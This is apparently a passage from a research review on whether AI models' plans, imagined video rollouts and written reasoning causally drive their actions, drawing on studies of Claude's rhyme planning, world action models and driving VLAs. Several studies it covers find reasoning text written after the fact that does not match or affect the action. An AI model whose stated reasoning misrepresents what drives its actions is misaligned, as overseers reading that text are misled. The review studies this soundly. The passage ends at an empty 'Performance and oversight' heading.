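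Leela's policy learns to imitate the visit counts of a tree search, so its output on the forgotten puzzles might still have matched its training target. To rule this out, the researchers ran that search on the puzzles with the original training settings. The target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and cautious play that works in ordinary games carried over to positions where it is a mistake.

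The complete engine recovers the forgotten moves if it searches long enough to overcome their low prior. This took more search with the final layer's probabilities than with those from the layer before. But on puzzles the network already solved, the final layer's probabilities made the search more efficient.

The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. They do not know how the network comes to favor safe moves, and Stockfish's features may not match the ones the network uses. Even so, a reader who took the winning line in the middle layers for the network's decision would have predicted the wrong move 8,648 times.

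### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet, it sometimes picks a rhyme well before it reaches the end of the line. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of components called features that often correspond to a recognisable idea or word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

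To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The features also shaped the words leading up to the last one. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word 70% of the time, though it sometimes didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

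The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the substitute network lacked the relevant features or the model had not planned the lines.

Anthropic repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to turn the words back into activations. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They then converted both versions into activations and steered Opus with the difference. The model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about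 half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions also contain invented details, so the successful edits are better evidence of a plan than the descriptions themselves.

Outside Anthropic, researchers have found something similar in open models, though often not at the line break. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models at the end of the first line, on either its last word or the line break, and could usually change the rhyme. A model that improvises could also produce this result by looking back at the altered word when it needs a rhyme, so steering alone doesn't show planning. For better evidence, they took finished second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the missing word. It chose one with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle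 of the line already led towards that rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that even larger open models do little planning when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that recognise the ends of lines of verse help produce the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four small models by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had presented similar models as replicating Anthropic's result. A correction in July limited the claimed replication to the finding that a single position matters, because in these models that position comes just before the rhyme.

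In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models to see whether the coming rhyme could be read from a model's activations, and whether changing those activations changed the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Swapping in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the outcome only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme. Most of that effect passed through five attention heads. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme information at the line break did not drive the choice of rhyme. The same swap had almost no effect, and both models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

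## Whether imagined futures steer robots and language agents

An imagined video of a robot's next few seconds is much easier to inspect than a rhyme hidden in a network's activations, but people can misjudge its effect in the same way. The robot may use the video to choose its movements, or the video may have no influence on them.

Most of the evidence comes from world action models (WAMs), robot controllers that predict future camera images along with the robot's actions. Developers usually build them by further training a video generator on demonstrations, which are recordings of people operating the robot.

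### How a rollout can connect to an action

A rollout can affect an action through *selection* or *conditioning*. In selection, the agent scores several imagined outcomes and takes the action that leads to the best one. In conditioning, the network that generates the action takes the rollout as an input. In *parallel prediction*, the network predicts a future and an action from the same camera image, and the predicted future cannot affect the action.

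A designer can guarantee parallel prediction through the attention mask, which fixes which tokens each token can draw information from. In a WAM, the tokens stand for parts of images and steps of an action. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, trained a network with this mask:

| Tokens | Draw on current image | Draw on future images | Draw on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | yes | no | no |
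| Future images | yes | yes | no |
| Actions | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row blocks the direct route from the future tokens to the action. The top row blocks an indirect route, in which the current-image tokens take in information from the future tokens and pass it on to the action. With both routes blocked, changing the future tokens cannot change the action if the weights and random noise stay the same. Fast-WAM leaves out the future tokens when it acts. If an operator kept them running to have a video to watch, the video would not affect the action.

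In some designs, the action influences the imagined future instead. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a network whose future branch uses the action's features, while the action never uses the future. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *GlanceWAM*, point out that another controller, LaWAM, generates its image of the goal from actions it has already predicted. Such an image is post hoc, although it may still accurately predict what the action will do.

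### Fast-WAM

Yuan and colleagues wanted to know whether WAMs need to imagine the future when they act, or only when they learn. Let *o* be the current image, *l* the instruction, *v* the future video and *a* the next block of actions. A WAM that imagines before acting computes

p(*a* | *o*, *l*) = ∫ p(*v* | *o*, *l*) · p(*a* | *o*, *l*, *v*) d*v*,

while Fast-WAM computes

p(*a* | *o*, *l*) = p(*a* | *z*(*o*, *l*)),

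where *z* is the video network's internal representation of the current situation, which takes a single pass to compute.

The integral can hold even if the video has no effect on the robot's actions. If the network gives the actions the same probabilities whatever the video shows, the second factor comes out of the integral and the rest integrates to 1. The robot then acts exactly as it would have without imagining anything.

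Fast-WAM still learns to predict video. Its training loss is the error on actions plus a multiple of the error on future video, and both errors are used to update the same video network. Yuan and colleagues trained four variants to separate the effect of this training from the effect of imagining the future when acting. They tested the variants on RoboTwin 2.0, which has more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks, and LIBERO, which has 40 simulated one-armed tasks.

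| Variant | Learns to predict video | Imagines when acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | yes | no | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | yes | yes, together with the action | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | yes | yes, before the action | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | no | no | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Imagining the future lowered average success on RoboTwin and raised it on LIBERO, by about one point at most. Leaving video out of training lowered average success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO.

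The researchers also had a real robot fold towels, after training on 60 hours of demonstrations. The variant without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Of the other three, the video-first variant succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished sooner. Fast-WAM also took 190 milliseconds to compute a block of actions, compared with 810 for the video-first variant. π0.5, a controller already trained on a large amount of robot data, outperformed them all.

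Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it during training. Hamrick and colleagues found much the same for MuZero's search on most of their tasks. But the four variants have different weights, so the comparison shows only that a robot trained to act without imagining the future can do about as well. The joint variant may still depend heavily on its imagined future.

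### One network with and without its imagined future

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *Utility-WAM* by training a single network with two masks, one that lets the action tokens use the imagined future and one that does not. They could then run the same weights with each mask from the same starting positions.

Imagination again barely changed average success, raising it by 0.8 points on LIBERO and lowering it by 0.8 on RoboTwin. On RoboTwin, 26 of the 50 tasks changed by no more than one point, but success fell by 54 points at pressing a stapler and by 34 at placing a can in a basket. The same pattern appears in Yuan and colleagues' results. Fast-WAM pressed the stapler in 90% of trials in tidy scenes and 97% in randomised ones, while the joint variant did so in 52% and 50%.

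In these tasks, the imagined future changed the robot's actions for the worse, so a small average effect on success does not mean that the robot acts independently of its rollouts.

*Utility-WAM* separates the size of the change from its benefit. Let *r* be the difference between the demonstrator's action and the action the robot would take without imagining. Let Δ*a* be the change that imagination makes, and *D* the number of values in an action. The reduction in squared error is

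(2⟨*r*, Δ*a*⟩ − ‖Δ*a*‖²) / *D*.

The first term is positive when the change points towards the demonstrator's action. The second always lowers the total, so a change in the right direction can still increase the error if it is too large. For a single value with *r* = 1, a change of 0.5 reduces the error by 0.75, while a change of 3 increases it by 3.

The researchers then trained a small add-on to correct harmful changes, which cut the two large losses to 6 and 14 points. They also trained a gate that decides whether a video is likely to help before generating it. On RoboTwin the gate skipped the video for 75.5% of decisions, so the agent had no rollout to show for most of its actions. Average success rose to 93.3%, higher than with imagination always on or always off.

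### When imagination helps

RoboTwin and LIBERO test robots on tasks they have practised, with plenty of demonstrations. In August 2026, Li, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* that the Fast-WAM design does worse when tasks are unfamiliar or demonstrations are scarce. Their model, LAWA, imagines a sequence of latent actions instead of images. Latent actions are compact codes for how the scene changes from one frame to the next.

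| Test | Fast-WAM design | Joint design | LAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, a tenth of the demonstrations | 56.0% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| RoboCasa, all demonstrations | 76.3% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 60.0% | 70.4% | 74.4% |

RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks. LIBERO-Plus tests robots trained on ordinary LIBERO under changed camera angles, lighting, layouts and other conditions. The joint design beat Fast-WAM by 2.5 points with full data, 8.1 with scarce data and 10.4 in unfamiliar conditions. The models shared demonstrations and training schedules but differed in size and in what they learned to predict, so imagination may not account for the whole lead.

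Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, found an even sharper split between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They trained two pairs of world action models, and in each pair only one model could use the imagined future to choose its actions. Access to that future raised success by 16.1% and 14.9% on LIBERO-Plus, which tests unfamiliar conditions, but lowered it by 2.3% and 4.0% on familiar RoboCasa tasks. The two groups agree that imagination helps considerably in unfamiliar conditions, but disagree about whether it helps or harms slightly in familiar ones.

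How far ahead the robot looks also matters. Wang and colleagues note that most WAMs imagine only the period covered by the current block of actions, about a second, during which the scene barely changes. GlanceWAM instead runs a background process that imagines a single frame about three seconds ahead, and it uses that frame for roughly four blocks of actions. On RoboCasa kitchen tasks, the version without imagination succeeded 64.4% of the time and the full system 72.2%. Success was 66.3% when the frame was 1.4 seconds ahead and 71.6% at three seconds, with no further gain beyond that. The short rollouts in the *Fast-WAM* comparison may have contained little information that wasn't already in the current image.

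Looking further ahead does not help with fine movements. On a real robot, GlanceWAM beat π0.5 in four of five tasks, but it scored 58% against π0.5's 72% at picking up a three-centimetre cube. The cube occupied only one or two tokens of the imagined frame.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, studied when in a task the imagined future matters. They compared a joint WAM with a version whose actions could not use the imagined future on five long tasks with a real robot, and recorded the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. Without the imagined future, a larger share of the failures came while the robot was searching for or approaching an object. These are shares of failures, not failure rates, so a fall in early failures automatically raises the share that come later.

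When different parts of the imagined sequence were disturbed, searching and approaching suffered most from changes to its middle and end, while grasping, placing and handing over suffered most from changes to its beginning. The researchers' own system, ProWAM, therefore estimates how far the task has progressed and adjusts how strongly the action draws on each imagined token, so the same imagined future can affect the action more at some moments than at others. It adds log β to the token's attention score, which multiplies the token's weight by β before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

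### Corrupting the imagined future

Few experiments have altered a WAM's imagined future and measured the effect on its action, and almost all of them date from the second half of 2026. In one, *Z-sight* (2026) used recorded tasks from a G1 robot and replaced the predicted future with the current image.

| Agent | Change to the imagined future | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint variant of Fast-WAM | Perturbed (*Forward Dynamics Models*) | Action error rises 4.4% on LIBERO and 5.5% on RoboTwin |
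| Two WAMs (Tang and colleagues) | Contents mixed with noise | Actions change by less than 1% |
| The same two WAMs | Order of the two future frames reversed | Actions change by 2.3% to 2.4% in familiar conditions and 12.8% to 14.4% in unfamiliar ones |
| *Z-sight* | Current image in place of the future | Action error rises 28.3% |
| LAWA | Latent actions replaced by noisy ones | Success falls from 80.8% to 52.2% |
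| LAWA | Latent actions shuffled | Success falls from 80.8% to 56.4% |
| GlanceWAM | Imagined frame set to zero | Success falls from 71.5% to 61.6% |

All of these agents use their imagined futures to some extent, but they differ widely in how much the contents matter. The noise Tang and colleagues added kept each channel's average and spread, and neighbouring parts of an image repeat much of the same information, so their agents may still have had enough to work with. LAWA's codes are far more compact, so the noise may have destroyed more of the information in them.

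The drop in score when an imagined future is corrupted can overstate the benefit of imagining. GlanceWAM scored 7.1 points higher with its imagined frame than a version that had never had one, but setting the frame to zero after training lowered its score by 9.9 points, to 2.8 below that version, because the network had come to rely on the frame. LAWA with noisy codes likewise did far worse than the Fast-WAM design, which imagines nothing. The agents trained with a tactical rule in Gomoku and Go developed a similar dependence.

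None of these experiments gave a robot a realistic video of itself doing something else, such as reaching for a different cup, and then checked whether the arm followed the video. *Z-sight* comes closest, because it replaced the predicted future with the current image, which is a plausible picture of a future in which nothing moves. But its result is an error score, so we can't tell whether the arm tried to stay still. The substituted image also lacked the noise that the predicted future normally carries, which could account for some of the error. There is good evidence that imagined futures influence robots' movements, but much less evidence that robots carry out what the pictures show.

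In GlanceWAM, Wang and colleagues overwrote small patches of the imagined frame with the matching parts of the current image. In one example, the action shifted most when the patch covered the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door, where the imagined contact takes place. The robot mostly did not need a sharp image, so a rollout's visual quality is a poor guide to its usefulness for choosing actions. A frame generated in one step smeared the arm and the object, yet success stayed within two points of that with 10 or 30 steps.

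### Choosing among imagined futures

A rollout influences the choice more directly when the planner compares predicted outcomes and selects the best. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a planner built around a language model that can interpret images. The language model proposes a goal, such as a position for the gripper, and ordinary control software turns it into movements. A world model then generates a video of those movements, and the language model corrects the goal if the video shows a problem. In one case the video showed a can hitting the rim of a basket, so the planner raised the gripper. The planner next simulates a grid of nearby goals and carries out the one whose outcome the language model ranks highest.

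The control was the same planner with the same language model and policy, given extra reasoning but no imagined video.

| Test | No imagination | One rollout and a correction | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks joined together | 42.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% |
| New layouts | 37.7% | 66.0% | 82.0% |
| New tasks | 40.0% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 10.0% | – | 65.0% |

These effects are many times larger than those in *Fast-WAM*, probably because the robot had no demonstrations of the whole task and so could not have learned the right movements in advance. For the new tasks, the world model also trained on trial runs in the test environment, which on the real robot were ten failed attempts. The control could not use what the world model learned from those runs, so the comparison measures the value of that experience as well as the value of looking ahead.

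Adding candidates has diminishing returns. The paper bounds how far the chosen action falls short of the best one. The part of the bound that depends on the number of candidates *N* shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions searched. For a position in space, *d* is 3, so halving that part takes eight times as many candidates. Errors in the world model and in the language model's judgement are separate terms in the bound, and extra candidates do not reduce them.

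A planner can also choose between rollouts without checking whether the task succeeds in them. Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, measure how well the imagined views from a robot's main camera and wrist camera fit together as one three-dimensional scene. The robot then carries out the action whose views fit best. Choosing among eight candidates raised success on RoboCasa from 66.3% to 68.4% for one world action model and from 80.8% to 82.5% for another. Because the score measures only this fit, the robot could still choose an action whose imagined views consistently show the task failing.

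To save time, they added a check that compares the motion in the first imagined video with the motion the planned action would give the gripper. The system generates more candidates only if the two directions differ by more than about 100 degrees. It did so at 26.2% of decisions on average, which kept about three-quarters of the gain. At the remaining decisions, the robot carried out its first action, and the rollout affected selection only by passing the check.

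The scoring also made more mistakes when there were more candidates. Zhao and colleagues counted a selection as false if the winning future looked almost identical to another candidate that had scored much worse. The rate of false selections rose from 7% with two candidates to 12% with eight and 32% with sixteen.

A rollout may contain useful information that the scoring does not use. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) trained probes to rank candidate actions by their outcomes. Averaged over eleven test conditions, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.19 for a probe of the imagined future and 0.15 for a probe of the real one. It was 0.01 for the value head, the part of the network meant to estimate how promising a state is. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that choosing among eight candidates with a value head gave 66.1% success on RoboCasa, no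 better than taking the first. The rollouts in such a system are a poor guide to why an action was chosen, even though they predict outcomes better than the score does.

### Language models as simulators

An agent can also use a language model to predict the outcome of an action. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect together. The game suits this test because a rules engine can compute what any set of orders would actually have done.

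A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it saw every player's orders, but 20.8% of the time when it saw only the agent's own orders, as an agent would in a real game. Larger models and longer histories did not close the gap.

The researchers then had an agent sample up to ten candidate sets of orders, use a simulator to predict the board after each, and play the set with the best predicted result. When the simulator was given the other players' orders, sampling more candidates improved the agent's actual results, and the best simulator did nearly as well as the rules engine. When it was given only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept rising with more candidates, but the agent captured almost no extra territory.

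Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the predicted value of candidate *i* is

*û*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is its true value and *e*ᵢ an error. Choosing the highest *û* favours overestimates, as Hamrick and colleagues suspected of MuZero's breadth-first search. If every candidate is really worth 0 and the errors are independent, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the winner's predicted value averages 0.56 with two candidates and 1.54 with ten. Its true value is 0 in both cases.

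After such a search, an agent usually displays the rollout for the orders it chose, which is the one most likely to overestimate the result. That rollout still caused the choice, because the agent would have played other orders if the simulator had predicted a worse board.

Ni and colleagues also identified a source of error specific to worlds with other players. A simulator given only the agent's orders must predict everyone else's, and its predictions may differ between candidates. The comparison then mixes the effect of the agent's orders with the effect of those differing predictions. When changing the agent's orders made no difference to the real board, Qwen3-8B predicted a difference 59.6% of the time if given only the agent's orders, and 29.4% of the time if given all players' orders. Using the same predicted opponent orders for every candidate should remove some of this error, much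 as Mahale's reuse of random draws removed the false effect of an irrelevant coin flip.

Errors also build up over several turns. When the agent played whole games inside a fine-tuned simulator that received only the agent's orders, it succeeded more often than in the real game. When the researchers replayed those orders in the rules engine, the orders succeeded far less often than plans made in the engine.

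Imagined games were more useful for training than for choosing moves. A small policy trained on 1,000 successful real games achieved its goal, keeping its starting territory, in 47.5% of test games, compared with 43.0% for one trained on 1,000 imagined games. Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones raised the rate to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from 2,000 real games. The simulator that produced the imagined games was given only the agent's own orders, and it was nearly useless for choosing moves under the same restriction.

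## Reasoning text written before a robot or car acts

Some robots and cars describe what they are about to do in words instead of generating images of it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements, and many recent VLAs first write a few sentences such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". One study of driving models found that these sentences hardly affect the movement, while another found that a wrong sentence ruins the decision.

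### Two routes to the movement

Let *x* be everything the model receives: images, an instruction and often the vehicle's own speed and recent positions. The model writes reasoning text *c* from *x*, then produces an action *a* from both:

p(*c*, *a* | *x*) = p(*c* | *x*) · p(*a* | *x*, *c*).

Some models output the action as more tokens, for example a list of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times. Others pass the language model's internal states to a separate network, called an action expert, that generates the movement.

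In both designs, *x* appears in both factors. As Lu, You and colleagues at NVIDIA point out in *TacitVLA* (2026), the model writes the text from *x* alone, so the text gives the action step extra computation but no extra information. If the network learns an easier way to get from *x* to a good action, it can choose the action without using the text. An easier way exists in driving, because a car's speed and last few positions largely predict where it will be three seconds later.

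### Removing the reasoning: DriveMind

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DriveMind to find out which inputs a driving model relies on. It has about 50,000 samples of recorded human driving in 61 kinds of situation. Each sample stores the images, the reasoning, the planned path and text inputs about the car separately, so that researchers can leave any of them out. The text inputs, which the paper calls priors, give the car's current motion, its last three seconds of movement and its navigation goal. They are unrelated to the policy prior of a search program.

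GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training samples. It was given the path that the human driver went on to take and was instructed to explain that path as if predicting it. A model can learn to write such post hoc explanations without learning to work out a path from them.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, for each combination of inputs. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans. Both scores range from 0 to 100, and the plans here are three seconds long.

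| Reasoning | Images | Inputs about the car | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| no | yes | all | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| no | no | all | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| yes | yes | no past movement | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| yes | yes | none | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning changed almost nothing, even when the images were left out too. Leaving out the inputs about the car lowered the open-loop score by 38 points and raised the collision rate from 2.15% to 6.58%. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning these models learn to write is a by-product, not a cause of the plan. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 further samples, with rewards for accurate paths, did not strengthen the link between the reasoning and the plan.

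Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention while it wrote its path. The share on the inputs about the car rose from 12% in the shallow layers to 27% in the final one, while the share on the images stayed below 3%. The reasoning received 17% in the shallow layers, 21% in the middle and 19% at the end. They interpret this as near-total disconnection between the reasoning and the path. But a fifth of the attention is a lot for text that supposedly has no effect, and attention weights don't measure how much an input affects the output.

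Their perturbation test is more informative. It adds a small false sideways velocity, a fraction δ of the car's speed *v*, to the text inputs and leaves the images alone. If **p** is the original endpoint of the plan, **p̃** the new one and *T* the length of the plan in seconds, the relative intervention degree is the average of

‖**p** − **p̃**‖ / (δ · *v* · *T*).

A value of 1 means the endpoint moved as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. A planner that checked its speed against the images should score well below 1. The reinforcement-trained model scored 1.00 at δ = 0.02 and 2.17 at δ = 0.10, where the endpoint moved 5.9 metres on average. GPT-4o, which had no driving training, scored 1.35 at δ = 0.10.

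This shows that the plan depends on the inputs about the car, but it doesn't show that the text has no effect. In a second version of the test, which also gives evidence about the text, the researchers mirrored the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the model's reasoning text still correctly supported one direction, but its planned path went in the other.

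### Replacing the reasoning: a wrong turn

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning text but not the network. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on data from the carmaker Li Auto, performs two tasks. In the navigation task, it reads signs in an underground car park and gives a command such as "turn right". In the path task, it writes five waypoints towards a target such as a parked car.

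The model normally generates its reasoning before it acts, which the paper calls think-then-act. The researchers intercepted this reasoning and replaced it with the same passage for every navigation sample. The passage describes a right-turn exit sign and concludes "turn right", whatever the camera shows. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the direction words.

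| Reasoning in place | Navigation F1 | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Fixed wrong passage | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| Own text, directions reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m |
| None (separately trained model) | 73.49% | 1.82 m |

F1 measures accuracy and penalises both wrong commands and missed ones. The collapse shows that the text can override the images when the model gives a command. The introduction also mentions controls with random or irrelevant text, but the paper reports no results for them. Those controls would show how much of the collapse any out-of-place text would cause.

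Reversing the directions in the text doesn't rule out simple copying, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does because the rest of the text still fits the scene. In their example, the edited text bases a decision to turn *right* on a *left*-turn sign for the lifts. A model that used the stated evidence might turn left, while one that copied the last direction in the text would turn right. Garcia's experiments with corrupted final lines found this kind of copying in small language models.

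The paper defines two measures of what the decision relies on. Let *d* be the correct decision, *v* the image, *q* the instruction and *r* the reasoning:

- visual conditional contribution: *c*ᵥ = log p(*d* | *v*, *q*) − log p(*d* | black image, *q*)
- reasoning conditional contribution: *c*ᵣ = log p(*d* | *v*, *q*, *r*) − log p(*d* | *v*, *q*, padding of equal length)

Because it compares the model's reasoning with padding, *c*ᵣ is the closest measure to a control with empty text. It averaged 1.81 for navigation, so the model's own reasoning made the correct command about six times as probable as padding did (*e*^1.81 ≈ 6.1). For paths it averaged 0.09, a factor of 1.1. The visual contributions were 0.25 for navigation and 0.48 for paths. The navigation figure may understate the role of vision, because the text can still describe the scene when the image is blacked out.

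### How both results can hold

A model that Lin and colleagues trained without reasoning did slightly better than the one trained with it, much as in DriveMind. As in the earlier worked example, a model that doesn't need its reasoning can still follow a false version of it.

That doesn't settle the matter, because Song and colleagues also replaced the overall decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another situation, and the scores barely changed, to 92.39 and 92.17. The open-loop score is coarse, though. At three seconds, a plan counts as a miss only if some point lies more than six metres from the human driver's path, so the false decision could have shifted the planned path by a few metres without affecting the score.

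The tasks probably explain more of the difference. The DriveMind models could extend the car's recent motion, whatever the text advised. Lin and colleagues' navigation model chose among a few commands, and its reasoning usually ended by naming one of them. On the path task, which had no such word to copy, the wrong passage added only 17 centimetres of error. Neither group tested this explanation directly by replacing the reasoning in a DriveMind model trained without the inputs about the car.

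In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four released driving models and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and expressed the result as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, edits to the meaning moved the path by about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by about 16%. These models' paths seem to depend more on having some text in the usual place than on its content. In Alpamayo 1.5, edits to the meaning moved the path by 14% to 19%, or up to 64 centimetres on average.

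An earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, has the same architecture but had only supervised training. It responded strongly to one kind of edit and weakly to the other two, which suggests that reinforcement learning tied the later model's path more closely to its text. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that reasoning helps a robot only after training that rewards success at the task. When the way actions played out changed, the success rate fell by 32.0 points for their robot with purely supervised reasoning and by 31.6 points for one without reasoning. DriveMind's reinforcement learning may have been too short, or its rewards too easy to earn from the car's own motion.

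Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the movement. When AutoVLA's reasoning named a left or right manoeuvre, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. That figure may understate how well Alpamayo's text matches its path, because many of its manoeuvres may be small nudges within a lane, which a bend in the road could hide. Still, AutoVLA's text described the direction more accurately, even though it has little influence on the path and Alpamayo's text has more.

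### When a correction reaches the action

Experiments on the robot model DeepThinkVLA seem to conflict in the same way, even though they use the same network. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a separate model to predict whether a VLA's reasoning will turn out correct while the VLA is still writing it. When the predicted chance is low, the system favours next words that make a correct ending more likely. This steering raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's claims about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot completed no more tasks than before.

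*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA a corrupted instruction and then inserted the reasoning the model had written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

The difference probably arises because text has the most influence when it supplies something that the robot's other inputs lack or get wrong. When the robot wrongly wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese, its cameras still showed an empty gripper, but when the instruction named the wrong object, only the reasoning contained the right one. Corrupting the reasoning also hurt performance mainly in tasks where language alone determines the goal.

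Steering worked better on Alpamayo 1.5. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate fell by 30.4% on a set of difficult drives. Karnik and colleagues picked those drives because the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. But steering also beat choosing the best of four unsteered traces, which should have benefited from the same effect.

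### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues then reversed the order. In decide-then-explain, the model writes its decision before its reasoning:

p(*d*, *r* | *v*, *q*) = p(*d* | *v*, *q*) · p(*r* | *d*, *v*, *q*).

When the model writes its explanation after choosing an action, the explanation can't affect that choice, although it may still be accurate. The paper reports a reasoning contribution of 0.00 for navigation in this order, but that result follows from the design and is not a discovery about the model.

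Navigation F1 rose to 74.50%, compared with 72.14% for think-then-act and 73.49% for the model that never learned to reason in text. Average path error fell slightly, to 1.80 metres. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the OpenVLA model succeeded 69.2% of the time when it decided first, compared with 67.1% when it thought first and 62.0% for a baseline without reasoning.

Early in training, when the network had learned little about driving, thinking first raised navigation F1 from 63.73% to 68.89%. Later in training, it lowered the score by about a point. Lin and colleagues suggest that a capable network already extracts what it needs from the image, so an imperfect description only hurts performance.

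They caution that the two orders also train the network differently, since one teaches it to decide from the image and text together and the other from the image alone. The scores therefore can't isolate the effect of the order itself. Their introduction describes a test that would help, in which a model trained to think first has to decide first without retraining, but the paper gives no results for it.

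The closest substitute is a model trained on an equal mixture of both orders. With the same weights, it scored 71.71% when it wrote its reasoning first and 74.04% when it wrote its decision first. So the order matters when the model chooses, at least if it was trained on both. Two general video models, without retraining, also answered questions better when the prompt asked for the answer first. They gained 1.1 to 4.1 points across three sets of questions, though none involved moving anything.

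### Learning from text that the action never reads

Lu and colleagues more cleanly separated the text's role in training from its role in action. They trained two versions of each model on the same images, reasoning and actions. The action expert could attend to the reasoning in the explicit version, but a mask blocked that attention in the other, TacitVLA. A third version never learned to write reasoning.

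| Success or score | No reasoning | Explicit | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (robot arm, changed conditions) | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| RMBench (robot tasks that need memory) | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |

Learning to write the reasoning improved the actions, but reading it before acting added almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about imagined video. TacitVLA was also faster because it acted without generating the text first. It took 127 milliseconds per driving decision, compared with 269 for the explicit version.

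The memory tasks complicate this result. In these tasks, the text names the current subtask, and the software adds it to a running list that the robot reads before later actions. TacitVLA writes each entry while the robot is moving, so the entry can affect the next movement but not the current one. In a task that requires pressing a button a set number of times, only the list records the count. TacitVLA succeeded in 74.3% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for the version without reasoning or a list.

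### Performance and oversight

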